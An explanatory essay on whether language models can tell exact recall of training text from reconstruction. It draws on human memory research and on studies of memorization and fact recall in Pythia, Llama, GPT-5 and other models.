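# Teaching language models to know whether they remember a fact exactly or are reconstructing it

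## What it means for a model's memory to be verbatim or reconstructed

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text. After training, it can answer questions about much of what the documents contained without having access to them. Sometimes it repeats a passage word for word. Sometimes it gives a correct fact even though it could not reproduce any sentence that stated it, and sometimes it fills a gap with something plausible. All three kinds of answer look the same to a reader. Someone who needs the exact words of a statute, or a reference to a real article, has to know which kind they are reading, so it matters whether a model can learn to tell them apart and say which it is giving.

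*Verbatim recall* means reproducing a stretch of training text word for word because the model has stored it. *Reconstruction* means producing a passage or a fact by filling gaps from patterns and associations, even if the result happens to be right.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

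The output also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model reaches the volume number of a journal article and gives "56" a probability of 0.55, "57" a probability of 0.20, "55" a probability of 0.15, and all other tokens a combined 0.10. Greedy decoding will always print 56, but plain sampling will print something else 45% of the time, so the model can print a wrong volume number even when its most probable candidate is right.

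The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them a little at a time to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training documents. After training, the model has only what these adjustments preserved, with no file of the documents to open. Researchers use the term *parametric memory* for what a model can produce from its weights alone.

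Text in the prompt is a second source. If a user pastes in the first page of the article, or a search tool adds a web page with the volume number, the model can copy the number from there. The digits "56" look the same whether they came from the prompt or the weights. The 0.55 doesn't show where it came from either, since a stored string or arithmetic about journal volumes could produce it.

### One reference, several ways to get it right or wrong

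"Does the model remember it?" combines three separate questions: whether the model has the exact wording or only the gist, whether it stored the information or inferred it, and whether its answer is true. A bibliographic reference helps separate them because it is short and anyone can check each field. Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965) appeared in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, volume 56, number 4, pages 208–216. Here is what a model might print when a user asks for this reference.

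It might print the whole entry exactly as it appeared in a reference list in the training data. It might get the author, title and journal right but print volume 57, because it stored those details but not the volume number. It might have no stored volume for this article and still print 56 by counting forward one volume a year, if the weights preserve the fact that the journal's 1960 issues make up volume 51. It might print a 1971 article by Hart that doesn't exist, with a believable title and page range. This is the standard example of a *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact. Finally, it might perfectly reproduce a misprint from a reference list.

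| What the model prints | Wording matches a source? | Stored or inferred? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full entry, recalled exactly | Yes | Stored | Yes |
| The right article with volume 57 | All but one field | Article stored, volume inferred | Not the volume |
| The right entry, with the volume worked out | Yes | Volume inferred | Yes |
| An article that does not exist | There is no source | Inferred | No |
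| An entry copied from a misprinted list | Yes | Stored | No |

So confirming that volume 56 is correct doesn't show whether the model stored it, and even an exact match with the training data doesn't settle the question. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions anyone can download, the start of a list of medical abbreviations. The model continued the list exactly as a training document did, and that sequence occurred only once in the training data. This counts as memorization under the usual extraction test, in which a model gets the opening of a passage and has to continue it word for word. But an earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached that document, produced the same sequence. A person who knew what SGOT and SGPT stand for, and had seen how such lists go, could also have produced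 it without having read the document.

Stored and inferred material can also alternate within a few words. The same group studied the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which most models of about seven billion weights can complete with "thank you very much". They replaced the model's internal values at one position at a time to see which replacements broke the continuation. The word "thank" depended on the name Dursley in the prompt, while "much" depended only on "very" and "thank", which the model had just generated. The researchers suggest that a model may store only some of the tokens in such a passage and fill in the others with general knowledge of English.

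### Where the vocabulary comes from

Psychologists argued about whether memory reproduces or reconstructs the past long before language models existed. Bartlett (1932), in *Remembering*, had people read a Native American ghost story, from a culture very unlike their own, and retell it later. They changed the details they could not understand. He described remembering as "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", built from a general attitude towards past experience and a few details that stand out, and he called it "hardly ever really exact".

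Textbooks turned Bartlett's experiments into the doctrine that memory is always unreliable. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that the experiments never supported so strong a claim and that Bartlett himself was partly to blame for the misreading. His own book reports a woman who still recalled two proper names from the ghost story about ten years later. In 1968 he wrote that he had not meant to rule out literal retrieval, only to say that it needs "special constricting conditions". On Ost and Costall's reading, his theory predicts accuracy as well as error. A *schema*, an organized body of past experience, transforms material that fits it badly but leaves material that fits it well mostly unchanged. This part of the theory does apply to models. A process that garbles a strange story can return a conventional one intact, so a correct answer doesn't rule out reconstruction.

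Valerie Reyna and C. J. Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory makes the distinction differently. In *A new intuitionism*, Reyna (2012) explains that people store a *verbatim* trace of the surface form (exact words, numbers, pictures) and, in parallel, a *gist* trace of the meaning. She describes the older view, that the mind extracts the meaning and then discards the wording, as a misconception that remains popular. Her main evidence comes from recognition tests. Shortly after people read some sentences, whether they correctly recognized a given sentence did not predict whether they would also falsely recognize a paraphrase of it. A week later the two were positively correlated, because by then people were accepting both based on the gist. When the experimenters had repeated the sentences and tested soon afterwards, the correlation was negative, because people used their memory of the exact words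 to reject the paraphrase.

Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the everyday example of someone who has read the words *pine*, *oak* and *willow*. A verbatim trace lets that person reject *maple*. A gist trace, "the names of a few trees", makes accepting it more likely, and occasionally the effect is so strong that the person vividly "remembers" seeing *maple*, which the theory calls phantom recollection. Verbatim traces also become inaccessible sooner than gist traces.

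Their paper examines a way of estimating how much each trace contributes to a person's answers, and the arithmetic is worth seeing once. The person labels each test word as old, similar or new. For a word that really is old, let V be the chance of retrieving its verbatim trace and G the chance of retrieving the gist if that fails. Let b be the chance of guessing that the word is at least related when both fail, and a the chance of settling on "old" rather than "similar" when there is no verbatim trace to go on. Then

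P("old") = V + (1 − V)·G·a + (1 − V)·(1 − G)·b·a.

With the illustrative values V = 0.5, G = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the result is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.67. The person correctly says "old" 67 times in 100, but in 17 of those cases has no exact memory of the word. The individual answers don't show which cases those are. Psychologists separate the two groups statistically, using several kinds of test word, and then check that the estimates change as expected. For example, repeating the words on the list should raise V without changing G, and it did in the early validation experiments.

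Reyna argues that calling memory "constructive" explains nothing unless the theory predicts when memory will be constructive and when it won't. The same objection applies to loose talk about models. She also points out that, other things equal, false memories based on gist stay more consistent from one interview to the next than true ones, which often start out verbatim and then fade. This may or may not hold for models, but the possibility should worry anyone who plans to ask a model the same question ten times and treat agreement as a sign of exact recall.

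Provenance, or where an output came from, has its own literature. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people attribute memories to sources, and uses it to discuss eyewitness testimony, misattributed familiarity and fiction that people come to take for fact. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the everyday example of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. In this framework, people infer a memory's source, partly from the quality of the memory and partly from what else they know, because memories have no label that names their source. For example, someone may decide that they imagined a remembered conversation because they have never met the other person.

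Hart studied something narrower, the feeling of knowing an answer one can't currently recall. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the procedure. People first tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they missed, they predicted whether they would recognize the answer. Then they took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found the feeling a relatively accurate guide to what was in memory. Nelson and colleagues, writing after two decades and dozens of experiments, summarized the standard finding as accuracy reliably above chance but far from perfect.

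### How far the analogy goes

Some of this applies well to models. Like people, they can reach the same answer in more than one way, and the answer does not show which one they used. Reconstruction can be accurate in both people and models. From the outside, a model's fluent invented reference looks a lot like phantom recollection.

In other ways, human and model verbatim memory share little more than a name. A human verbatim trace includes the font, color and setting in which a word appeared, which are clues to its source. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text, but doesn't require them to record which document an adjustment came from. Human verbatim memory fades with time, whereas a model's weights don't change after training stops. Fuzzy-trace theory's central claim, that people store wording and meaning separately, also looks doubtful for models, because exact wording seems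 to depend on the gist in results from the Stanford AI Lab group. The group found that memorized words mostly depended on abstract features in the model's middle layers, so that an altered prompt about "Mr and Mrs Weasley" triggered the same recitation as the original about the Dursleys.

Source monitoring can also mean keeping track of who supplied which words in a conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models word pairs and asked whether the user or the model had supplied the second word. When the question came immediately after the pair, the models identified their own words every time, since the word was just above in the text. After a block of other pairs, accuracy fell to 66% for the user's words and 48% for the models' own, where chance is 50%. These were open models released by spring 2025, and stronger ones may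 well do better. The task only concerns text from earlier in a conversation, so a model could pass it perfectly and still be unable to tell a volume number it had recited from one it had worked out.

### Measuring whether a model can tell

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and 40 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

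*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups, here right answers and wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and the maximum of 1 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

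Nelson and colleagues tested 32 students and reported a correlation of 0.29 between the feeling of knowing and later recognition, which gives a human baseline for comparison. Their statistic, gamma, compares pairs of items, leaving out ties. A pair is in the right order if the student recognized the item with the stronger feeling of knowing and missed the other. Gamma is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.29 means that about 65 pairs in 100 were in the right order. This probably understates how accurate the feeling is, since people sometimes guess right on a four-option test.

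Calibration and AUROC measure different things, though people often treat them as one. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and attaches "60% confident" to every answer, its calibration is perfect. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the scores don't help a user tell which 40 are wrong. A model that says 99% on all its right answers and 98% on all its wrong ones is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1, and anyone who noticed the pattern could sort its answers perfectly. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess their own performance, distinguishes the two as metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Sensitivity matters more for telling recall from reconstruction, because a developer can fix a miscalibrated score afterwards by relabeling its levels, but no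 relabeling can make a constant score informative.

The difference matters in practice for *abstention*, when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Suppose the model abstains on 30 of the same 100 questions, 60 of which it would answer correctly. If its confidence is 60% on every question, it can only choose the 30 at random. On average it then withholds 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 60% of the remaining 70 are still right. If it instead uses a signal that leads it to withhold 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones, it gives 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises to 79%.

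Such a signal may not appear in the model's output. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these vectors, such as whether the answer will turn out to be right. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (2.0, −1.0), and training has given the probe weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the constant, which gives 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The standard logistic function turns 0.8 into a probability of 0.69. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and researchers score the probe on questions it did not see in training. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the probe may instead be detecting something simpler, such as how famous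 the subject of the question is.

### From a difference to an action

A model's claim to remember a text word for word is credible only if, among other things, reciting and reconstructing are different processes inside the model. The Harry Potter experiment suggests that, where they do differ, a model may switch between them from one token to the next. An accurate report on a reference might therefore have to cover each field separately, because the model could have stored the title but filled in the volume number.

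The difference between verbatim and reconstructed memory also has to leave an internal trace that later steps of the computation can access, and researchers can use probes to look for one. The model's report has to depend on that trace, which is a stricter requirement than being correct. For example, a developer could train a model to add "please check the page numbers" to every reference it prints. The advice would be sound, but because it never varies, it would carry no information about how the model remembers a particular article.

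Two kinds of test can expose this sort of empty report. Researchers can alter the trace and see whether the report changes with it. They can also adapt a comparison from human memory research. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) compared each person's own feeling of knowing with the general difficulty of the question, to look for what it called privileged access, knowledge of one's own memory that outsiders lack. If a table of how hard each question is for models in general predicts a model's errors as well as the model's own report does, there is little reason to think the report draws on anything private.

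The model then has to act on its assessment of its memory. Liu and colleagues describe metacognition as a loop of monitoring and control, in which assessing one's own performance changes what one does next. For a doubtful answer, the control step may be to abstain. For exact wording, it is usually better to fetch the text. With Hart's article, that means putting the journal's own record into the prompt and copying the volume number from there, where a reader can check it.

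## Exact strings: how Pythia models recite and how they guess

The easiest kind of memory to check is a string that a model can reproduce exactly. The usual test takes 64 consecutive tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 32, and has it continue with greedy decoding. If the next 32 tokens all match, the string is *extractable*. The Pythia models learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text and code. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a public list of every sequence in the Pile that passes this test. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, the list has about 1.87 million entries. In each case, the model may have stored the string or worked it out.

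### How demanding an exact match is

To recite a passage word for word, a model has to get every token right, so the chance of reciting it is the product of the probabilities of each correct token. If each has a probability of 0.99, plain sampling produces a 50-token passage in full about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). At 0.90 per token, which is still high enough to suggest that the model knows the text well, the figure is about 0.5%.

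Greedy decoding hides this difference because it prints the full passage in both cases, provided the right token is always the most probable one. It can also make a well-remembered passage look forgotten. Suppose 49 of the 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, and the last has 0.40 while a wrong token has 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, so the passage fails the test, but sampling would produce the whole passage about 24% of the time.

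*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with the probability that a user gets the exact text at least once after sending the same prompt n times. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, this probability is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.1%, it reaches 50% after 693 attempts. Calculating q doesn't require making any of these attempts, because a single pass of the model over the text gives the probability of each token, and multiplying them gives q.

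*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, and counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%. That takes an average probability of about 87% per token. Most of the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the books. But with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, extractable passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages with q of at least 50% covered 43% of it. The researchers then gave this model the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", kept feeding its own output back to it, and had software insert the next chapter heading whenever it would have stopped. With no other help, the model generated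 a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

To test whether a good enough model of English could have written those passages without having stored them, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on novels published after Llama's training ended. In one of these novels, no passage reached a probability of even 10^−13 percent, leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations. A match with a long stretch of a novel is therefore very strong evidence of storage. Cooper (2026) notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that production models also memorize large amounts of copyrighted text.

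We learn much less from a failed extraction. In Llama 3.1 70B, extractable passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A model can hold far more of a text than a short prompt brings out, so "I can't recite this" may be true only for the prompt that was tried.

### Exact strings that nobody needs to store

Novels are unusually hard to predict word for word, and much of the text on the web is easier. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports strings that models completed exactly even though the researchers had filtered them out of the training data. One was a calendar that began "Friday, December 19 Saturday, December 20 Sunday," and continued in the same way. Another was a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. Given the entry for Washington and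 the start of the one for Adams, the model finished Adams's entry and added Jefferson and Madison with the right years. Completing the calendar only requires continuing a pattern, while completing the list also requires facts, which the model could have learned from thousands of other pages.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, tried to estimate how common such cases are. Call the prompt p and the continuation s. Bayes' rule gives

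P(s | p) = P(s) · P(p | s) / P(p).

The continuation can therefore be probable for two reasons. It may be common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or it may be tied to this particular prompt, which makes P(s | p) / P(s) large. Tiwari and colleagues calculate this ratio, estimating P(s) by averaging the probability of s after 5,000 random pieces of training text. Suppose a continuation has a probability of 0.5 after its own prompt. If it averages 0.2 after random prompts, the ratio is only 2.5, and the model would often have produced it anyway. If it averages 0.0001, the ratio is 5,000, which shows that the continuation is tied to its prompt.

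In the largest models tested from two older open families, Llama and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under the usual definition failed the stricter one. The 90% figure is for four-token names of people, places and organizations, which are easy to guess. More surprisingly, about 40% of a sample of 50-token continuations were also common, even though they came from passages that each occur only once in the Pile.

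These percentages are rough. Tiwari and colleagues set the cutoff for each model from strings they already considered easy to predict, which doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. They also checked their measure against the more direct method, retraining a model without the string, on only 50 strings of natural text in a small model, and found a correlation of 0.71. Still, the result for strings that occur once is a problem for anyone who relies on length alone to identify memorization. Cooper explains that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" can turn up by coincidence. That minimum is sensible for a novel, but a model can produce 50 tokens of a calendar without having memorized them.

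### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

Prashanth and colleagues used fixed rules to divide the extractable strings into three groups. They use "reconstruct" only for repeating text and counting sequences, which is narrower than the general sense of filling gaps from patterns.

| Group | Rule | Share for Pythia 12B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite | More than five copies in the training data | 83.7% | A Bible verse with 175 copies |
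| Reconstruct | Five copies or fewer, and the text repeats or counts upward | 2.9% | The numbers from 181 to 202 |
| Recollect | Everything else | 13.3% | A legal list of child-custody factors with 2 copies |

Their main evidence for the division is that it helps to predict what a model will memorize. They trained simple statistical predictors on features of each string, such as its number of copies, the rarity of its tokens and how predictable the model found it. Using one predictor for each of the three groups was more accurate and better calibrated than using a single predictor for all strings. The three predictors also beat three others built on a division that a computer search had chosen. The exception was the recollect group, where the predictor produced many false positives. Different features also mattered in different groups. Further copies made memorization more likely for rare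 strings but hardly mattered once a string had passed the five-copy threshold. Rare tokens made recollection less likely.

So the groups are useful for prediction, but that doesn't show that the model produces the strings in each group in a different way. The rules also sort some strings oddly. A passage from Revelation that lists 12,000 people from each tribe of Israel counts as recitation because it has seven copies, though each line mostly repeats the one before. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that the recollected code consists largely of templates that their rules were too narrow to catch.

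The recollect group matters most here, because it seems to show models memorizing text after seeing it only a few times. It also grows fastest with size, from 4.5% of the extractable strings in the smallest Pythia model to 13.3% in the largest. (The paper prints 11.34% for the largest, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) give reasons to doubt this reading in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, the study that includes the Harry Potter interventions described earlier. They manually examined the rare strings that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce, which made up about 6% of their sample of memorized strings. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% differed only slightly from other text, for example in spacing or punctuation. Another 17% were repetitions or counting sequences, and 8% combined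 frequent patterns in a way that the prompt specified. None of the strings clearly required memory of one particular document.

They also tested single exposures directly, by inserting a new passage once into Pythia's training data, continuing the training, and checking every ten steps how much of the passage the model could reproduce. The 6.9B model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, or about 5 when they had shuffled the passage into nonsense. In the 12-token test, the model updated its weights after every 128 examples. Pythia's original training used 1,024, and the model reproduced less as this number grew. A 32-token match from one exposure therefore looks very unlikely in models of this size.

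If that is right, some of the growth in recollection may really be growth in guessing. Consistent with this, Tiwari and colleagues found that as models got larger, they reproduced more strings, but the share of those strings strongly tied to their own prompt generally fell.

### A classifier for guessing and recall

The rules so far depend on the text and how often it occurs. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked instead for a difference in the model's attention weights. Each layer of a model contains several *attention heads*, which let each token draw on the tokens before it. For a 64-token string, a head produces a triangular grid of numbers showing how much each token drew on every earlier one. Repeated text produces diagonal lines in the grid, because each token draws heavily on its counterpart in the earlier copy.

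Dentan and colleagues combined the heads in each layer into one grid, which gave them a stack of 36 grids per string for Pythia 12B. They trained convolutional neural networks, which are often used to classify images, to predict a string's group from its stack. These networks can recognize a pattern anywhere in an image, which suits attention grids because a repeated phrase makes the same diagonal line wherever it occurs. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,000 strings from each group and tested them on another 2,000, using Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B.

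They repeated this for 54 ways of dividing the strings into groups. They reasoned that if a division matches real differences in how the model uses attention, a small classifier should learn it quickly. They ranked each division by the lowest F1 score among its groups. A group's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of its members and is usually right when it assigns a string to that group.

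The older division, with a fourth group for text the model had not memorized, scored 64.7%. The classifiers did worst on the recollect strings, which they often confused with the other groups. The best division scored 89.0% with only three groups: *guess*, for extractable strings whose continuation largely follows from the prompt; *recall*, for all other extractable strings; and text the model had not memorized. Three groups are easier to tell apart than four, but the three-group scheme still leads after adjusting for chance. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and perfection is 100, it scores 84 and the best four-group scheme scores 64.

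The runner-up, which kept Prashanth and colleagues' narrow template rule and merged all the other memorized strings into one group, scored 87.7%. So the gain came mostly from no longer separating often-copied from rarely copied text, and the new definition of guessing added little. Dentan and colleagues conclude that copies help a string get into memory but don't change how attention processes it afterwards.

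To find which layers mattered, the researchers traced the classifiers' decisions back to the parts of the grids that favored the correct group over the others. The lower layers stood out for guessing, with a peak at layer 6 of 36 and diagonal lines linking the continuation to the prompt. The upper layers stood out for recall, especially the last one, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it. The researchers think the model uses these short links to fill the gaps between the tokens it has stored.

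### Does the classifier detect a process or a kind of text?

The 89% result doesn't establish that a classifier can identify recall by looking inside a model, because of how the groups are defined. A memorized string counts as a guess if it fits the template rule or if its two halves score above a cutoff of 0.5 on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording. Once the string is known to be extractable, anyone can apply this rule without looking inside the model. Repetitive text also produces diagonal lines in attention grids, so a classifier could score well on this group just by detecting repetition, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do.

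Separating recalled text from text the model had not memorized is more interesting, because that label depends on what the model does. But a classifier might be recognizing genre, since the strings that Pythia reproduces include many software licenses, legal passages, Bible verses and pieces of web code. A cleaner test would compare two models on the same text, only one of which had trained on it. Huang and colleagues built such pairs for their own experiments, and a classifier that could identify which model had trained on the text would be much better evidence of a memory signal.

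Recall is also defined by exclusion. The list of presidents shares almost no wording between its two halves and fits neither template, so it would count as recall if a Pythia model reproduced it, even though a model can complete it from separately learned facts. The guess group covers only strings that a model can work out by copying from the prompt. Strings worked out in other ways are counted as recall, along with those the model has actually stored.

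The grids cover all 64 tokens, including the 32 that the model has just produced, so a classifier of this kind could label a finished quotation but couldn't warn the model before it started quoting.

### Where the stored part sits

Finding the layers through a classifier is indirect, and Dentan and colleagues say it would be valuable to alter the attention weights and observe the effect. Huang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, though not on the guess and recall groups. They took a partly trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters and continued its training twice on nearly identical data, adding a set of new passages to only one run. They then gave both models the opening of a memorized passage and copied internal values from the model trained on it into the other.

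After the copying, the second model could often produce the next memorized token or two but almost never four in a row, which suggests that the passage isn't stored in one place. Even producing one token often didn't require the first model's weights. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the researchers copied only the input to a component and let the second model's version of the component process it. This worked noticeably less often in a few early layers, which the researchers think probably store some of the memorized material. The second model also predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens without any copying.

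Attempts to erase memorized text are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues tried two methods of adjusting the weights of a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, to make it forget passages. Afterwards, the original prompts still produced 22% of the passages in full. When the researchers started the prompts at a different point or replaced words with synonyms, the figure rose to 56%. Cruder changes to a prompt disrupt recall more. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, shuffled and replaced tokens at random, and the overlap between Pythia's output and the memorized text fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

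Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memory is so bound up with general language ability that removing it without harming the model will be very difficult. Newer work suggests that this may be too pessimistic about suppressing recitation, even if it is right about how the text is stored. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (October 2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim memorization in Pythia and in the older GPT-2-XL. Some heads can matter more than others for recitation without any of them containing the text. But for Pythia, the study samples from the same public list of extractable strings, which includes calendars and counting sequences as well as scripture. A drop in the number of strings recited therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model lost stored text or became worse at continuing patterns.

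### How far the Pythia results carry over

Researchers keep using Pythia because its full training data is public, which is rare, not because it resembles current models. Some of the findings seem to hold in other models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for memorized text in OLMo-2-1B, an open model from a different family, and again found many licenses and other boilerplate. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compared several families and found that larger models memorize more in all of them. It also found that a small set of attention heads is important for most kinds of memorized text.

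The distribution of those heads across the layers was consistent within each model family but differed between families, which the study attributes to how each family was trained. Dentan and colleagues' finding that guessing occurs in lower layers and recall in higher ones may therefore apply only to Pythia. The amount of memorized text also varied between families by a factor of up to 100, and more capable models did not always memorize more.

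Pythia 12B and Llama 3.1 70B both trained on the same collection of pirated books. Cooper and colleagues could extract 91% of the first Harry Potter book from the Llama model and 0.4% from Pythia, counting only passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of producing in full. Long passages from novels are the strings for which guessing is easiest to rule out, but the Pythia models, which researchers have examined most closely for signs of recall, can recite hardly any.

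## Facts without the sentence: what models store and what they can reach

People ask models for facts far more often than for passages, and a model that can't recite a sentence about a subject may still answer questions about it. To study how that happens, researchers need facts that a model can only have learned from documents they control. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write fact sheets for 100 fictional events and turn each sheet into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on the questions it could not answer without seeing the text.

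They then continued training several open Llama and Gemma models. Each batch was 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text, and the questions were never in the training data. A document counted as recalled verbatim if the model's output matched its last 50 tokens exactly.

As the documents were repeated, the models went from completing almost none of the endings to, in the strongest models, completing all of them. They began learning the facts earlier, with accuracy on four-option questions already rising in the first 500 or so training steps, after fewer than five passes through the documents. When invented text made up half or all of each batch, the models seemed to go straight to memorizing the wording, without first learning anything more general.

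Models memorized the fact sheets fastest but, oddly, improved least on the questions after training on them, although a sheet states its facts more plainly than any news article. Training on varied documents worked much better. There were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models also saw each sheet more often, and the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Memorizing a sentence is therefore neither necessary for a model to learn the fact in it nor enough for the model to use that fact well.

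However, accuracy also rose on questions about events the researchers had left out of training, almost as much as on the others. A model can't remember a document it wasn't trained on, so it must have reconstructed those answers, perhaps from patterns in what GPT-4o tends to invent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning the style.

### Encoded facts and known facts

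Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, because its weights and training data are secret. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test behavior instead. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran it on 13 models with and without *thinking*, the intermediate text a model can write before its answer.

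One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two tasks test whether a model has stored this fact. In the first, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the second, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two name Paterson and ask for the band. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

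A model answers each question q eight times, and another model grades the answers. With c correct and i incorrect answers, the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i).

A fact counts as *encoded* if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks, and as *known* if it is above 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions. Suppose a model gets eight tries at each task and question. It completes one passage correctly six times, answers the two direct questions correctly seven and five times, and answers the two reverse questions correctly five and three times. The fact is encoded, since 6/8 = 0.75, but not known, since 3/8 is below 0.5. The model always does the passage tasks with thinking turned off, so that it can't reason its way to the name first.

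These definitions give five profiles. The table shows how the facts divide among them for two of the strongest models tested and a smaller open model.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
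| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. That range comes from the paper's introduction, while its detailed results work out at 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Models trained to think recover 40–65% of the facts they encode but don't know directly. For GPT-5, the share is 64% (21.5 out of 33.7).

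Larger size mostly helps models store facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Newer models don't always store more, though. GPT-5.2, for example, encoded only 92% of the facts.

So when one of these models gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has usually stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. If the model answers "I don't know", that may accurately describe what it can produce from this question but still be wrong about what its weights contain.

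### Does a completed passage show storage?

A model might complete the passage by guessing instead of recalling it. It gets about 100 words of context, and a good reader can often predict a name or a place from that much text.

Calderon and colleagues tried to filter out such cases. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose only answers that the preceding text doesn't give away, which ruled out "South Africa", for example, as the location of an airline based in Johannesburg. Further prompts checked that only one answer fitted and that it couldn't be guessed from common sense. About 36% of the 33,709 candidates passed. A later check for trivial questions removed almost a third of the remaining facts.

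All of this depends on a model's judgment of what can be guessed. The researchers didn't measure how often models complete such passages about facts they have never seen. One prompt's example of a suitably difficult case is a stadium in Athens that was refurbished and then hosted the ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. A well-read person could guess that without having heard of the stadium. Asking eight times doesn't help, because a model confident in its guess will repeat it.

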